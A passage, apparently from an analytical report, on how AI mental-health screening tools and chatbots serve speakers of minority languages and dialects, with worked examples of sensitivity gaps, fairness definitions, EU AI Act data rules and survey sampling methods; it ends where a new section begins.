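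One program turns a spoken Telugu question into text, and another translates the text into English. An LLM then finds an answer in material that the hospital's clinicians have approved, and the translation software puts the answer into Telugu. If each of these four steps preserved the meaning 95 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, about 81 per cent of questions would get through intact. A further check confirms that the answer comes from the approved material. This guards against invented advice, but the answer could still be a reply to a mistranslated question.

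The app also converts conversation into scores on a four-point scale: not at all, a little, quite a bit, very much. A Hindi speaker who reports *bahut* pain might mean either of the top two. If the software always chose the higher one, Hindi speakers would seem to be in more pain than Telugu speakers who felt the same. The developers would need to check how the app scores such words in each language before doctors could compare scores across languages.

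Working with the hospital led to the most useful finding so far, which the usual measures of translation quality had not shown. Dipti Misra Sharma, who leads the translation work, says the models produced excellent "textbook Hindi" but "Patients wanted their Hindi." The team is now adjusting the software to sound more conversational. IIIT Hyderabad gives no error rates for any of the eight languages. The pilot with patients had ethics approval but had not started when the article appeared.

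The same two institutions have also published training data. *Patient-Centric Question Answering* (Zechariah, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 45,000 LLM-written conversations between patients and health workers about cancer and cystic fibrosis, in ten languages including Dogri and Assamese. Language experts rated the conversations and discarded the poor ones. The training set has 95,696 question-and-answer pairs in English and 204 in Assamese. Zechariah and colleagues tested three small models as a baseline but averaged the scores across all ten languages, which hides any gap between them. Even the smallest test set, in Kannada, has 672 questions, so they could have reported each language separately.

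Bhashini, the Indian government programme behind BandhuCare's translation software, plans to collect the everyday phrases people use for symptoms and match them to medical terms. IANS's *Multilingual AI can improve access to medical information* (2026) reports the plan, citing an official statement. Such a list would help little with *manoshik chap*, which has no single medical equivalent.

Tele MANAS, the Indian government's free mental health helpline, opened in 2022 and offers 20 languages. Trained counsellors take the calls, so offering a language requires having someone on shift who speaks it, not just translating a menu. If only two counsellors speak a language, callers may find nobody available at night, when many people are at their worst. Figures for calls received, calls answered and waiting times would have to be broken down by language to reveal this. Twenty languages also leave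 many people out, since Zechariah and colleagues put the number of languages spoken in India at 121.

Wysa, a mental health app that combines a chatbot with human support, is available in Hindi as well as English. It has more than seven million users in 105 countries, according to Imperial College London's *Wysa and Imperial to test AI mental health tool for girls*, but that total doesn't show how many of them write in Hindi or how they fare. Wellcome has awarded Wysa £5.3 million to adapt a programme that Wysa calls "clinically validated" for adolescent girls in rural India. The grant will also pay for a trial of the Indian version, which is needed because earlier trials support the programme only for the kind of people who took part and the version they used. If the girls in the new trial speak several languages, the results will have to be split by language to show whether the programme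 works in each.

Another Wellcome grant, *Bridging the Treatment Gap with AI-Enhanced Supervision (BRIDGE-AI)*, supports a tool that gives feedback to counsellors in India. The project team plans to draw on more than 4,000 therapy sessions held in Hindi. Mandal and colleagues found no clinical dataset from India, so this would be a large addition even if privacy rules prevent the recordings from being shared. The team also plans a pilot trial that will measure patients' outcomes as well as counsellors' performance.

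In Nigeria, the company FriendnPal runs OurPadi (*padi* is Nigerian Pidgin for "friend"). AfricaNewsAnalysis' *An African-built AI is making mental health support more accessible* (2026) describes it in a profile of its founder, Esther Eruchie. Users can type or speak to a chatbot, keep a journal, record their moods and contact a human therapist. The software also checks the chats for signs that someone needs more help.

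A Pidgin name and a voice option don't show that the chatbot can understand spoken Pidgin. The profile mainly covers Eruchie's reasons for founding the service and can't replace a test. A test could start with idioms like *my head dey heavy* from the Nigerian recordings and count how often the chatbot recognizes them and refers the user to a therapist. Human therapists are a useful safeguard, but if the software identifies which users need them urgently, it may miss those whose language it handles worst.

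### Records that could be split by language

Companies that run chatbots already hold data that would show how speakers of different languages fare. In *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, Vota (2026) criticises a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The study found that 2.9 per cent of about 4.5 million conversations were emotional or personal, but gave no breakdown by country or language. That share is about 130,000 conversations, so even a language used in one in a thousand of them would account for 130. A commentary from UC Riverside (2025) similarly accuses OpenAI of holding back records of how people use its products.

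The Bangladesh team and the makers of BandhuCare have not yet published outcomes for patients in any language. Future results can be broken down by language only if someone recorded what each patient speaks. The interface language doesn't reliably show this when the menu leaves out the patient's own language.

Hospitals are in a better position, since many already record whether a patient needs an interpreter. Notes on patients who need one may differ from other patients' notes in ways that would mislead a tool trained on them. If a Bengali-speaking patient in London reports *manoshik chap*, the interpreter might say "tension" and the doctor might write "anxious". A classifier's input would then contain only "anxious" and not the patient's own phrase. The note may also mention fewer symptoms, because a 30-minute interview has room for only about 15 minutes of conversation when an interpreter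 repeats every sentence.

To measure this, a hospital could match patients who needed an interpreter with others who had the same diagnosis, on the same ward and with a similar length of stay. It could then compare how many symptoms the notes mention, how often they quote the patient and whether they record an answer about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who speak the patients' languages should also interview a sample of both groups. Otherwise a symptom nobody wrote down would look the same as one the patient didn't have.

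Incident reports are harder to interpret, because someone has to notice an error before anyone can report it. In England, where AI scribes got drug names and diagnoses wrong, a patient who reads English could check a note and object, but one who reads only Bengali can't check an English summary of her own session. Few complaints from Bengali speakers would therefore be weak evidence that the scribes are safe for them. If a service recorded the language of everyone it treats and everyone who complains, it could at least see which groups never complain.

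### Funding for tests of chatbots

In 2026 Anthropic offered $5 million for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, including how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. Applications closed on 21 September. Vota estimates that the money is enough for three to ten teams, with a typical grant of $500,000 to $1.5 million, and notes that Anthropic can't veto or delay their findings.

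The announcement doesn't ask for languages other than English. The accompanying guidance, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, lists "regional and linguistic variation" last among 14 desirable qualities, and mentions slang, coded terms and local crisis services. Applicants should take these into account "based on the region and risks you're targeting". A test in English for American users would meet that condition if it covered American slang and helplines.

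A test in Hinglish would also meet it but would take more work. The guidance recommends that teams use at least 100 different items for long conversations and check automated scoring against human experts. Separate results for five languages would therefore need about 500 conversations and clinicians who can read each language. A grant of the size Vota describes could probably pay for that, so it could also fund the missing test of suicidal messages in Hinglish if somebody proposed it.

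An earlier call from OpenAI (2025) was more explicit about language but offered less money. Its suggested topics included how expressions of distress vary across languages, and how well safeguards work with slang and low-resource languages. The grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, with a total of up to $2 million. UC Riverside's commentary compares these grants with the median of $642,918 for research projects at the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024. A grant of $100,000 could pay for a modest set of test messages, but hardly for a study that follows patients. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 entries, so a shortage of interested researchers is not the main obstacle.

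### Who the field evidence leaves out

A problem that affects one user in 50 has only about a one in five chance of coming up among 12 randomly chosen interviewees. The 12 Indian interviewees weren't a random sample, and a problem that affects only people who don't speak English could not have come up among them. The 69 Bangladeshi cases are biased the opposite way, towards poor women whom one charity had already reached, so they can't show how the assistant would do with men or with people in areas where the charity doesn't work.

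Much of the information about these tools comes from their makers. IIIT Hyderabad published the account of BandhuCare, and Wysa announced its own grant. Makers know their tools well and can be frank, as Sharma was about textbook Hindi. But they choose what to publish, and a company would have little reason to announce it if its Hindi version missed more people in danger than its English one.

People who never use a tool leave hardly any trace in its data. One of the Indian students downloaded a mental health chatbot and gave up when it asked for her phone number. Its makers would have had, at most, a record of an unfinished registration. A woman who borrows her brother's phone might not start registering, since any confirmation message would go to him. If a Ho speaker opens the app, finds only Hindi and English, and closes it, the data will contain no message in Ho, and it will look from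 the usage figures as if nobody needs the language.

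## Calculating who is missed

This example uses invented figures to convert a gap in sensitivity into numbers of people. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 adults for depression, of whom 8,000 speak the standard language and 2,000 speak a dialect. In each group, one in ten people has depression. The tool has a specificity of 90 per cent in both groups, meaning that it correctly clears 90 per cent of people without depression. Its sensitivity is 85 per cent for standard speakers and 55 per cent for dialect speakers. A 30-point gap is large but plausible, since the gap was wider in the test on Twitter users in seven countries.

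| | Standard speakers | Dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 680 | 110 |
| Ill and missed | 120 | 90 |
| Well but flagged | 720 | 180 |
| Well and cleared | 6,480 | 1,620 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 86.5% |

Dialect speakers make up 20 per cent of the people screened and 43 per cent of the ill people the tool misses. An ill dialect speaker is three times as likely as an ill standard speaker to be told that nothing is wrong. The accuracy figures barely reflect this because only a tenth of each group is ill, so a 30-point gap in sensitivity changes accuracy by 3 points. A program that cleared everybody would be 90 per cent accurate, more accurate than the tool in either group.

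Developers still rely heavily on figures like these. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 papers on mental health from language-technology venues and found that half used only standard measures such as accuracy and F1. Overall F1 in the example is 0.59, compared with 0.62 for standard speakers alone, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either.

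### What the test set hides

The tool's overall sensitivity in this service is 79 per cent (790 of 1,000 ill people). If dialect speakers made up only 2 per cent of the ill people in the developer's test set, the reported sensitivity would be 84 per cent (0.98 × 85 + 0.02 × 55). A health service that bought the tool on that figure would have no reason to suspect that it misses nearly half of ill dialect speakers.

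*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, points out that splitting the results by group helps only if the test set includes enough ill people from the smaller group. A test set of 10,000 people with 2 per cent dialect speakers would include 200 dialect speakers, of whom only about 20 would be ill.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how many people in the test set are ill. Many research corpora are half depressed and half healthy, like the two Twitter corpora that Aguirre and colleagues audited. On such a set, 89 per cent of the tool's alarms for standard speakers would be right. In the service, where one person in ten is ill, only 49 per cent are. The drop is steeper for rarer outcomes. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculated that if an algorithm's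 alarm raised a person's estimated odds of suicide tenfold, about one alarm in a thousand would be right in the general population.

### Definitions of a fair tool

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) lists the common definitions of fairness between groups, with their formulas. Three of them are easy to check in the example.

| Definition | What has to match | Standard | Dialect |
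|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity ("equal opportunity") | Share of ill people flagged | 85% | 55% |
| Equal meaning of an alarm ("predictive parity") | Share of flagged people who are ill | 49% | 38% |
| Equal alarm rates ("demographic parity") | Share of everyone flagged | 17.5% | 14.5% |

Calibration applies to tools that give a risk instead of a yes or no. A tool is calibrated within groups if, in every group, the risk it states matches the share of people who are ill. If it gives 100 dialect speakers a risk of 30 per cent each, about 30 of them should turn out to be ill. If 45 are, the tool understates their risk, and a clinician who trusts the number will send too few of them for help.

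Calibration alone is a weak safeguard for screening. A tool that got no information from the dialect could give every dialect speaker the average risk of 10 per cent. It would be perfectly calibrated for them, but with any threshold above 10 per cent it would miss all 200 who are ill.

These definitions can conflict. The share of alarms that are right is

(sensitivity × share ill) ÷ (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share well)

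so it depends on how common the illness is. Suppose the tool had a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent for everyone, but 20 per cent of dialect speakers were ill. An alarm would then be right 68 per cent of the time for a dialect speaker and 49 per cent of the time for a standard speaker. Making the alarms mean the same would require making the error rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits three papers from 2017, by Kleinberg, Chouldechova, Pleiss and their colleagues, with showing that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when illness rates differ. (A tool that never made a mistake would escape the conflict.)

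That theorem doesn't excuse the tool in the example, because both groups have the same illness rate. The tool has lower sensitivity for dialect speakers, and its alarms are less likely to be correct for them. A better model could fix both problems at once. In practice, the illness rate among dialect speakers is uncertain, because it usually comes from a translated questionnaire that may undercount illness among them. A developer who attributes a gap to different illness rates should have to show where the rate for dialect speakers came from.

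### The price of a lower threshold

The easiest fix is to flag dialect speakers at a lower score. Suppose that raises sensitivity for them to 85 per cent and lowers specificity to 70 per cent. The tool now finds 170 of the 200 ill dialect speakers instead of 110. It also raises 540 false alarms instead of 180, or six more for each additional case found, and only 24 per cent of its alarms are correct.

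Half-hour follow-up interviews with every dialect speaker flagged would take 355 hours instead of 145. A clinic with one counsellor might not manage that, and then the extra 60 people would be no closer to treatment. Healthy dialect speakers would also be three times as likely as healthy standard speakers to get a false alarm. That may be tolerable if an alarm leads to a friendly conversation, but much less so if it leads to a police visit or a note in an employer's file.

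The service would also have to know who speaks the dialect to apply the lower threshold. Software often can't detect this, and some people won't want to say.

### Training a model to narrow the gap

Fairness-aware training changes what the model learns instead of where the service draws the line. It alters the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible. Junias and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with their BERT-type model on DAIC-WOZ, the corpus of English clinical interviews they had used to compare groups. With the "worst-group" loss, the model trains on the error of whichever group it currently serves worst. The "fairness-regularised" loss adds a penalty to the usual one:

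total loss = ordinary loss + λ × largest gap between two groups' losses

where λ sets how heavily the gap counts. The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for each group. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the two, from which the specificity follows.

| Group (depressed participants) | Ordinary training | Worst-group loss | Fairness-regularised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (21) | 71% / 80% | 63% / 67% | 98% / 16% |
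| African American (9) | 46% / 96% | 74% / 71% | 98% / 15% |
| Hispanic (3) | 0% / 100% | 88% / 69% | 100% / 16% |

With ordinary training, the model found none of the depressed Hispanic participants. With worst-group loss, it found most of them, but about three in four of the Hispanic participants it flagged were not depressed. For White participants, it became worse at both finding depression and avoiding false alarms, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.65. For African American participants, balanced accuracy barely changed (0.71 to 0.72). The model had mostly become more likely to flag them, which a lower threshold might have achieved without retraining.

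The fairness-regularised model is useless as a screening tool because it flagged about 84 per cent of the people who were well. Yet it scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the study's fairness measure, where 1 is perfect. Junias and colleagues call the measure "equalized odds", which normally requires equal false-alarm rates as well as equal sensitivity. They calculated it from sensitivity alone, so a model that flags everybody would get a perfect score.

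Even the better results are unreliable. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't make a sensitivity of 88 per cent reliable when it is based on only three depressed people. The published figures also imply that close to half of the White participants tested after retraining were depressed, compared with about a quarter before, so the two sets of scores probably come from different selections of people. Another study of the same corpus, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025), tested its method on 49 people, of whom only seven women and seven men were depressed.

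Instructing an LLM to be fair worked little better. Junias and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally whatever their race or gender. With one example interview in the prompt, the gap in sensitivity between men and women shrank from 7 points to 3, but the gaps by race did not change consistently.

All of this was in English, and Junias and colleagues say they don't know whether it holds for speakers of other languages. Such training also needs data from people in each group, labelled by group, so, like rebalancing, it doesn't help speakers who are missing from the corpus.

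### Whether to use a tool with a known gap

The argument for using an AI tool that works better in some languages than others starts with how little care many people get without one. The median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, a 2025 release from PAHO, the World Health Organization's Americas office. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* reports that about half the world's population lives in countries with one psychiatrist for every 200,000 or more people.

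General clinics also miss people with depression. In *Recognition of depression by nurses in primary healthcare in Zimbabwe*, Muduma, Kaiyo-Utete and colleagues (2026) screened 200 patients at four clinics in Harare just after they had seen a nurse. Twelve scored 11 or more on the PHQ-9 in Shona, the country's main language, and 44 screened positive on a local questionnaire for depression and anxiety. The nurses had recognised none of them. Shona has no word for depression, and its nearest idiom, *kufungisisa* ("thinking too much"), can also describe ordinary worry. In *Under detection of depression in primary care settings*, Fekadu, Demissie and colleagues (2022) pooled four reports from low- and middle-income countries and found that clinicians detected 7 per cent of patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

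At that rate, clinicians would find 14 of the 200 ill dialect speakers in the example, and the uneven tool would find 110. (The comparison flatters the tool a little, because some people who score 10 on a form aren't depressed, so clinicians who "missed" them were right.)

Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024) defend this kind of reasoning in *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*. Their example is software in Singapore that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It caught 100 per cent of cases among Chinese patients, 99.3 per cent among Indian patients and 97.1 per cent among Malay patients, who already had the worst access to specialists. Human graders can miss as many as one case in ten, so Malay patients would still be better off with the software, even if the gap between groups widened. Muyskens and colleagues conclude that a biased tool is permissible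 if the benefit is significant and every group shares in it. They think the argument would be much weaker if Malay patients gained nothing, though compensation might still justify using the tool.

They also depend on the gap being small, and a gap of 3 points is very different from one of 30. Some people can lose out even when their group gains. Suppose clinicians rely entirely on the tool, and that they and the tool miss people independently of each other. Where clinicians alone would find 7 per cent of cases, 102 ill dialect speakers gain a diagnosis from the tool and six lose one, because the tool misses them and nobody looks further. Muduma and colleagues cite a review, mostly of richer countries, in which clinicians recognised 47 per cent of depressed patients. At that rate, 58 people would gain a diagnosis and 43 would lose one. If clinicians alone would find more than 55 per cent of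 cases, dialect speakers as a group are worse off with the tool.

Those 43 people are the strongest argument against deployment. A woman who hears that she is fine may stop asking for help, and her doctor may stop looking. Spittal and colleagues show how often algorithms can miss the most serious cases. They pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mainly from health records, and found a sensitivity of 45 to 82 per cent. At the low end, the algorithms had put more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide in the low-risk group. They judge such algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and recommend that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm have their needs assessed. None of the 53 studies came from South Asia or Africa.

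A service could avoid much of this harm by giving more care to people the screening tool flags and never ending someone's care because the tool didn't flag them. This rule would be hard to follow in a crowded clinic, where screening tools are attractive because they let staff skip people.

The gap is also hard to see, because nobody re-examines the people the tool clears, and the 90 missed dialect speakers appear in the records as healthy. A manager would see that the tool flags 14.5 per cent of dialect speakers and 17.5 per cent of standard speakers, and would naturally conclude that depression is less common among dialect speakers. Dialect speakers would make up 14 per cent of confirmed cases but are 20 per cent of the people who are ill, so a budget based on confirmed cases would give them too little. If the developer retrains the tool on these records, it will learn from 90 depressed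 dialect speakers labelled as healthy. Interviewing a random 200 of the cleared people in each group would reveal the gap, since about ten of the dialect speakers and about four of the standard speakers would turn out to be ill.

A third course is to use the tool only for standard speakers. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) compare delaying a tool for everybody, releasing it to everybody, and releasing it only to the groups it serves well. They defend the decision not to offer men a breast cancer model built on data from almost a million women, because the data on men were too sparse for reliable predictions and leaving men out makes none of them worse off. They would also accept leaving out a group with a history of mistreatment if including it would do more harm than good. When a group is left out, they want patients told about the gap,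 extra services for the group and an urgent effort to collect its data. If an inaccurate tool still helps a group overall, they would release it to that group too and state how accurate it is for them.

Language fits this scheme less well than sex does. *Generalization*, a paper on AI in patient care, objects that excluding people for social or cultural reasons rather than biological ones may repeat the neglect that left them out of the data. Vandersluis and Savulescu also assume that excluded patients fall back on ordinary care. Where ordinary care finds 7 per cent of cases, excluding dialect speakers protects them from the tool's errors but leaves 186 of 200 cases undiagnosed.

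All of these positions depend on the tool's sensitivity for the group and the share of cases that clinicians already find, but few services have these figures.

Borrowing sensitivity and specificity figures from another study is risky. In an earlier validation, the Shona PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 69 per cent, almost the same as the tool with the lowered threshold. At that specificity, the form should have flagged 62 of the 200 patients in Harare even if nobody was ill, but it flagged only 12. The specificity must have been far higher among these patients than in the validation, and the sensitivity may have differed too.

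### People with no error rate

The calculations so far cover only people who got a result. Suppose the district also has 1,000 adults who speak a language the tool doesn't offer, and 100 of them are depressed. The tool's sensitivity stays at 79 per cent, because sensitivity counts only people who were screened, but the tool finds only 72 per cent of all 1,100 depressed adults in the district. The 100 depressed people it never screened outnumber the 90 dialect speakers it missed, and no definition of fairness would include them, because each one compares groups that have scores.

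A fuller estimate multiplies three shares:

share of ill people found = share reached × share with a usable result × sensitivity

Suppose the service reaches 80 per cent of ill dialect speakers, because the rest have no phone or don't want to use one. Suppose 93 per cent of those it reaches get a usable result, roughly the share of Lebanese helpline transcripts that were still usable after translation. With a sensitivity of 55 per cent, the tool finds 41 per cent of ill dialect speakers. Raising sensitivity to 85 per cent would bring that to 63 per cent. The service reaches none of the people whose language the tool lacks, so it would find none of them however sensitive the tool became.

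The share reached is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on how many ill people never contacted the service. Counting them requires a household survey in the languages concerned.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit law on the subject. Its data rules, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the maker intends to use the system on, and reflect the place and setting of use. Makers must look for biases likely to harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs feed into its later inputs, as they would if a developer retrained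 a screening tool on its own records. They must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

The article sets no minimum number or share for any group, and it doesn't mention language or dialect. Whether a dataset is representative enough depends largely on the tool's intended purpose, which the maker writes. A company that says its tool is for speakers of standard German could argue that a corpus without dialect speakers is representative enough. A clinic in a dialect-speaking region might still buy the tool.

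These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices. A tool already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

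A depression screening tool sold as a medical device would usually fall under the later date. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's update, explains that only a narrow category of devices may escape the high-risk class, such as some self-certified low-risk devices. But self-certified products can have gaps in their training data. Vandersluis and Savulescu describe one such product, a Google skin-checking app released in Europe in 2021, whose underlying model was trained on 16,530 images, 46 of them showing the darkest skin type. A wellbeing chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose probably isn't a medical device.

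The duties on medical devices could still be reduced. The 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit several requirements, including the one on data, where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. In its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, treats the current revision of the EU's medical device rules as a chance to reopen the question.

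Makers and users of AI systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if other data won't do and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. This change took effect before the regulation's main duties and makes gaps easier to find. For example, a hospital could compare a tool's missed cases by patients' ethnic background. The regulation does not require such checks for systems outside the high-risk class.

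## Sampling and collecting from missing speakers

The AI Act leaves makers of high-risk systems to decide how to close the gaps they find in their data. The cheapest method is weighting, which needs no new data.

### What weighting can repair

Weighting makes each person from an under-represented group count for more. The weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the corpus. In the invented district from the earlier explanation of audits, Santali speakers were 25 per cent of adults but only 40 of the 2,000 people in the corpus, so each would need a weight of 12.5. The three with a depression label would then count as about 37 people. If one of them had unusual writing habits, those habits would affect the model as much as if a dozen people shared them. The corpus had no Ho speakers, so weighting could not make up for their absence.

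Large weights also make estimates less precise. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* uses to combine face-to-face and telephone interviews in Indonesia, measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The result is the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise. For the district's corpus of 2,000 people, it is about 450, and nearly all of the loss comes from the 40 Santali speakers.

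Recruiting extra people from the small group and weighting them down is much better. Suppose 2 per cent of a population speak a dialect. A proportional sample of 5,000 would include 100 of them, of whom perhaps ten would be depressed. If the team recruits 1,000 dialect speakers and 4,000 others, each dialect speaker gets a weight of 0.1 (2 ÷ 20) and everyone else 1.225 (98 ÷ 80). The weights add up to 5,000 and their squares to 6,012.5, so the effective sample is about 4,160 (5,000² ÷ 6,012.5). The team has ten times as many dialect speakers and loses 17 per cent of its effective sample for the whole population.

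### How many speakers a test needs

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual formula for the number of people needed to measure a tool's sensitivity:

people needed = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ (L² × P)

where S is the expected sensitivity, L is the acceptable margin of error on either side, P is the share of people who are ill, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For a sensitivity of about 55 per cent and a margin of 10 points, the tester needs about 96 ill speakers. If one person in ten is ill, that means recruiting about 960 people for each dialect. The ten ill speakers in the proportional sample would give a margin of about 31 points. Cutting the margin from 10 points to 5 would take four times as many people, about 3,800.

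The sample of 960 is a minimum. For a sensitivity of 50 per cent and the same margin and illness rate, the formula also gives about 960, but the table in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives 1,040. Illness may also be rarer than expected. At the Harare clinics, 12 of 200 patients scored high on the PHQ-9, and at that rate finding 96 such patients would take a sample of 1,600.

The same table gives a sample size of only 208 if half the participants are ill, a proportion that is easier to reach by recruiting on a psychiatric ward. But those patients' illnesses were severe enough for somebody to notice, and a tool will probably detect them more easily than the cases that clinics miss.

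Neighbours also tend to resemble one another, so 960 people from three villages provide less information than 960 from sixty. In the US *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study*, clustering, weighting and oversampling together made the variance of a typical estimate 3.7 times that of a simple random sample. With the same increase, a team would need about 3,550 people to match the precision of a simple random sample of 960. A survey of one dialect could avoid some of this increase by spreading its interviews widely.

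If two groups each include 96 ill people, the margin of error is 10 points for each group's sensitivity and about 14 points (10 × √2) for the gap between them. A 5-point gap could therefore easily be chance, though a 30-point gap would be obvious. *KAISEN* estimates that reliably detecting a 5-point gap takes about 8,000 patients per group. Even that may be too few, since its own simulation detects the gap only 73 per cent of the time at that size. The typical group in its benchmark had 308 test patients, and the group of uninsured Black patients had 30.

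### Sampling by district and dialect

In stratified sampling, a team divides the population into groups, called strata, and decides in advance how many people to recruit from each. *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand* describes a compromise between proportional and equal samples, in which each stratum's sample is proportional to the square root of its population. For 5,000 people in the invented district, the options look like this:

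| Home language | Share of adults | Proportional | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 50% | 2,500 | 1,850 | 1,250 |
| Santali | 25% | 1,250 | 1,310 | 1,250 |
| Bengali | 15% | 750 | 1,010 | 1,250 |
| Ho | 10% | 500 | 830 | 1,250 |
| Effective sample, whole district | | 5,000 | 4,600 | 3,620 |

Proportional sampling gives Bengali and Ho speakers fewer than 960 places each. The square-root rule gives only Ho speakers fewer than 960, and the team could fix that by moving 130 places from Hindi to Ho.

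Sampling by language label alone is too coarse, because a quota for "Hindi" tends to fill up with whoever is easiest to record. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of Indian speech sampled by place. Coordinators recruited at least 800 people in each of 165 districts, balanced by gender and spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 70, and encouraged them to speak as they do at home. Nobody could contribute more than 15 minutes. The collection covers 105 languages, while none of the 20 other collections in the paper's comparison covers more than 23.

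The average is 960 speakers per district, which is also the number needed to test a screening tool on one dialect. But nobody assessed these speakers for depression, and the speakers in a district may be divided among several languages. Most of the recordings are still in a few major languages, so a mental health project would need quotas for dialects within each district.

Some of the quality rules would also cause problems in a depression study. Speakers had to show identity documents to prove they were native to their postal area, which would exclude migrants and many refugees. Software flagged recordings with a pause longer than a second, and depressed people often speak slowly. Reviewers from the district checked whether each speaker sounded local, so a reviewer who knew only the majority dialect could flag a minority speaker as an outsider.

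### Reaching people who don't write

The VAANI speakers looked at photographs and said whatever came to mind. This method works for people who can't read and for languages without a script. Pulikodan and colleagues also expect it to reduce the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. But a photograph of a market is unlikely to prompt anyone to talk about sleeplessness, and the rules barred pictures of people. A mental health study could instead play a recorded question in the dialect, such as "How have you been sleeping?", much like the prompts in the Nigerian Pidgin pilot.

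Clinics are the easiest place to recruit, since a clinician can assess people on the same visit, but they miss anyone who never seeks care. Community health workers who visit homes can reach some of these people, and usually know which families speak Ho among themselves. But a woman may not want to tell a health worker who is also her neighbour that she thinks about dying. The worker could instead introduce her to an interviewer from another village who speaks the dialect.

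### Speakers who recruit one another

Minority speakers scattered across a city may not appear on any list or attend the same clinic. Respondent-driven sampling finds them through their own contacts. A team chooses a few starting participants, called seeds, and gives each a handful of coupons to pass on to people they know. The team pays each recruit for taking part and for each person they bring in, and gives them coupons of their own.

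People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so a common correction weights each recruit by one divided by the number of eligible people they know. Suppose 50 recruits each know ten other speakers, and 20 of these recruits are depressed. Another 50 recruits each know 40 speakers, and ten of these recruits are depressed. The raw rate of depression is 30 per cent. The weighted rate is (20/10 + 10/40) ÷ (50/10 + 50/40), or 36 per cent, because the recruits with fewer contacts count for more and are more often depressed.

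This correction assumes that recruits choose at random among their contacts, and that chains run long enough for the choice of seeds not to matter. Both assumptions often fail. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* (Rudolph, Nance and colleagues, 2024) examined recruitment in rural parts of the United States. Of 562 seeds, 251 recruited nobody, and only 8 per cent started a chain of five or more waves. On some traits, people tended to recruit others like themselves. The payments also caused a problem, since 20 people enrolled more than once. The team removed those duplicates and the 31 people recruited through them.

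Researchers in rural Uganda were able to check a respondent-driven sample against census data they already had on all 2,402 male household heads in 25 villages. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, found that men in their twenties had less than half the odds of being offered a recruitment coupon that men over 50 had, probably because neighbours didn't regard unmarried men as heads of households. Among men with a reported offer, 69 per cent of the richest took part, against 85 per cent of the poorest. The reward was soap, salt or school notebooks worth about a dollar.

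*Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling*, by McCreesh, Frost and colleagues, found that the sample was generally representative but that the standard corrections didn't reduce its biases. The 2013 paper tested an extra weight based on who received coupons and who then came. This weight cut the error in estimates of wealth by 38 per cent and of tribe by 29 per cent, but hardly changed the error for age. A dialect survey could collect the same information by asking recruiters whom they approached.

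*Conflict-related violence and mental health* reports a survey that used the method to recruit Congolese women refugees in Kampala. The survey began with two seeds and a single office near the city centre, so it probably missed women who couldn't get there. The method is also imprecise. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 networks of sex workers and drug users in which the variance was usually five to ten times that of a simple random sample. At that rate, the sample of 960 would have to grow to between 4,800 and 9,600, which is more speakers than some dialects have in a city. The method is therefore more useful for finding speakers than for estimating error rates.

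In a depression study, the coupons should go to anyone who speaks the language. If they were only for depressed people, anyone who received one, or saw it handed over, would know that the giver thought the recipient was depressed.

### Who labels the words

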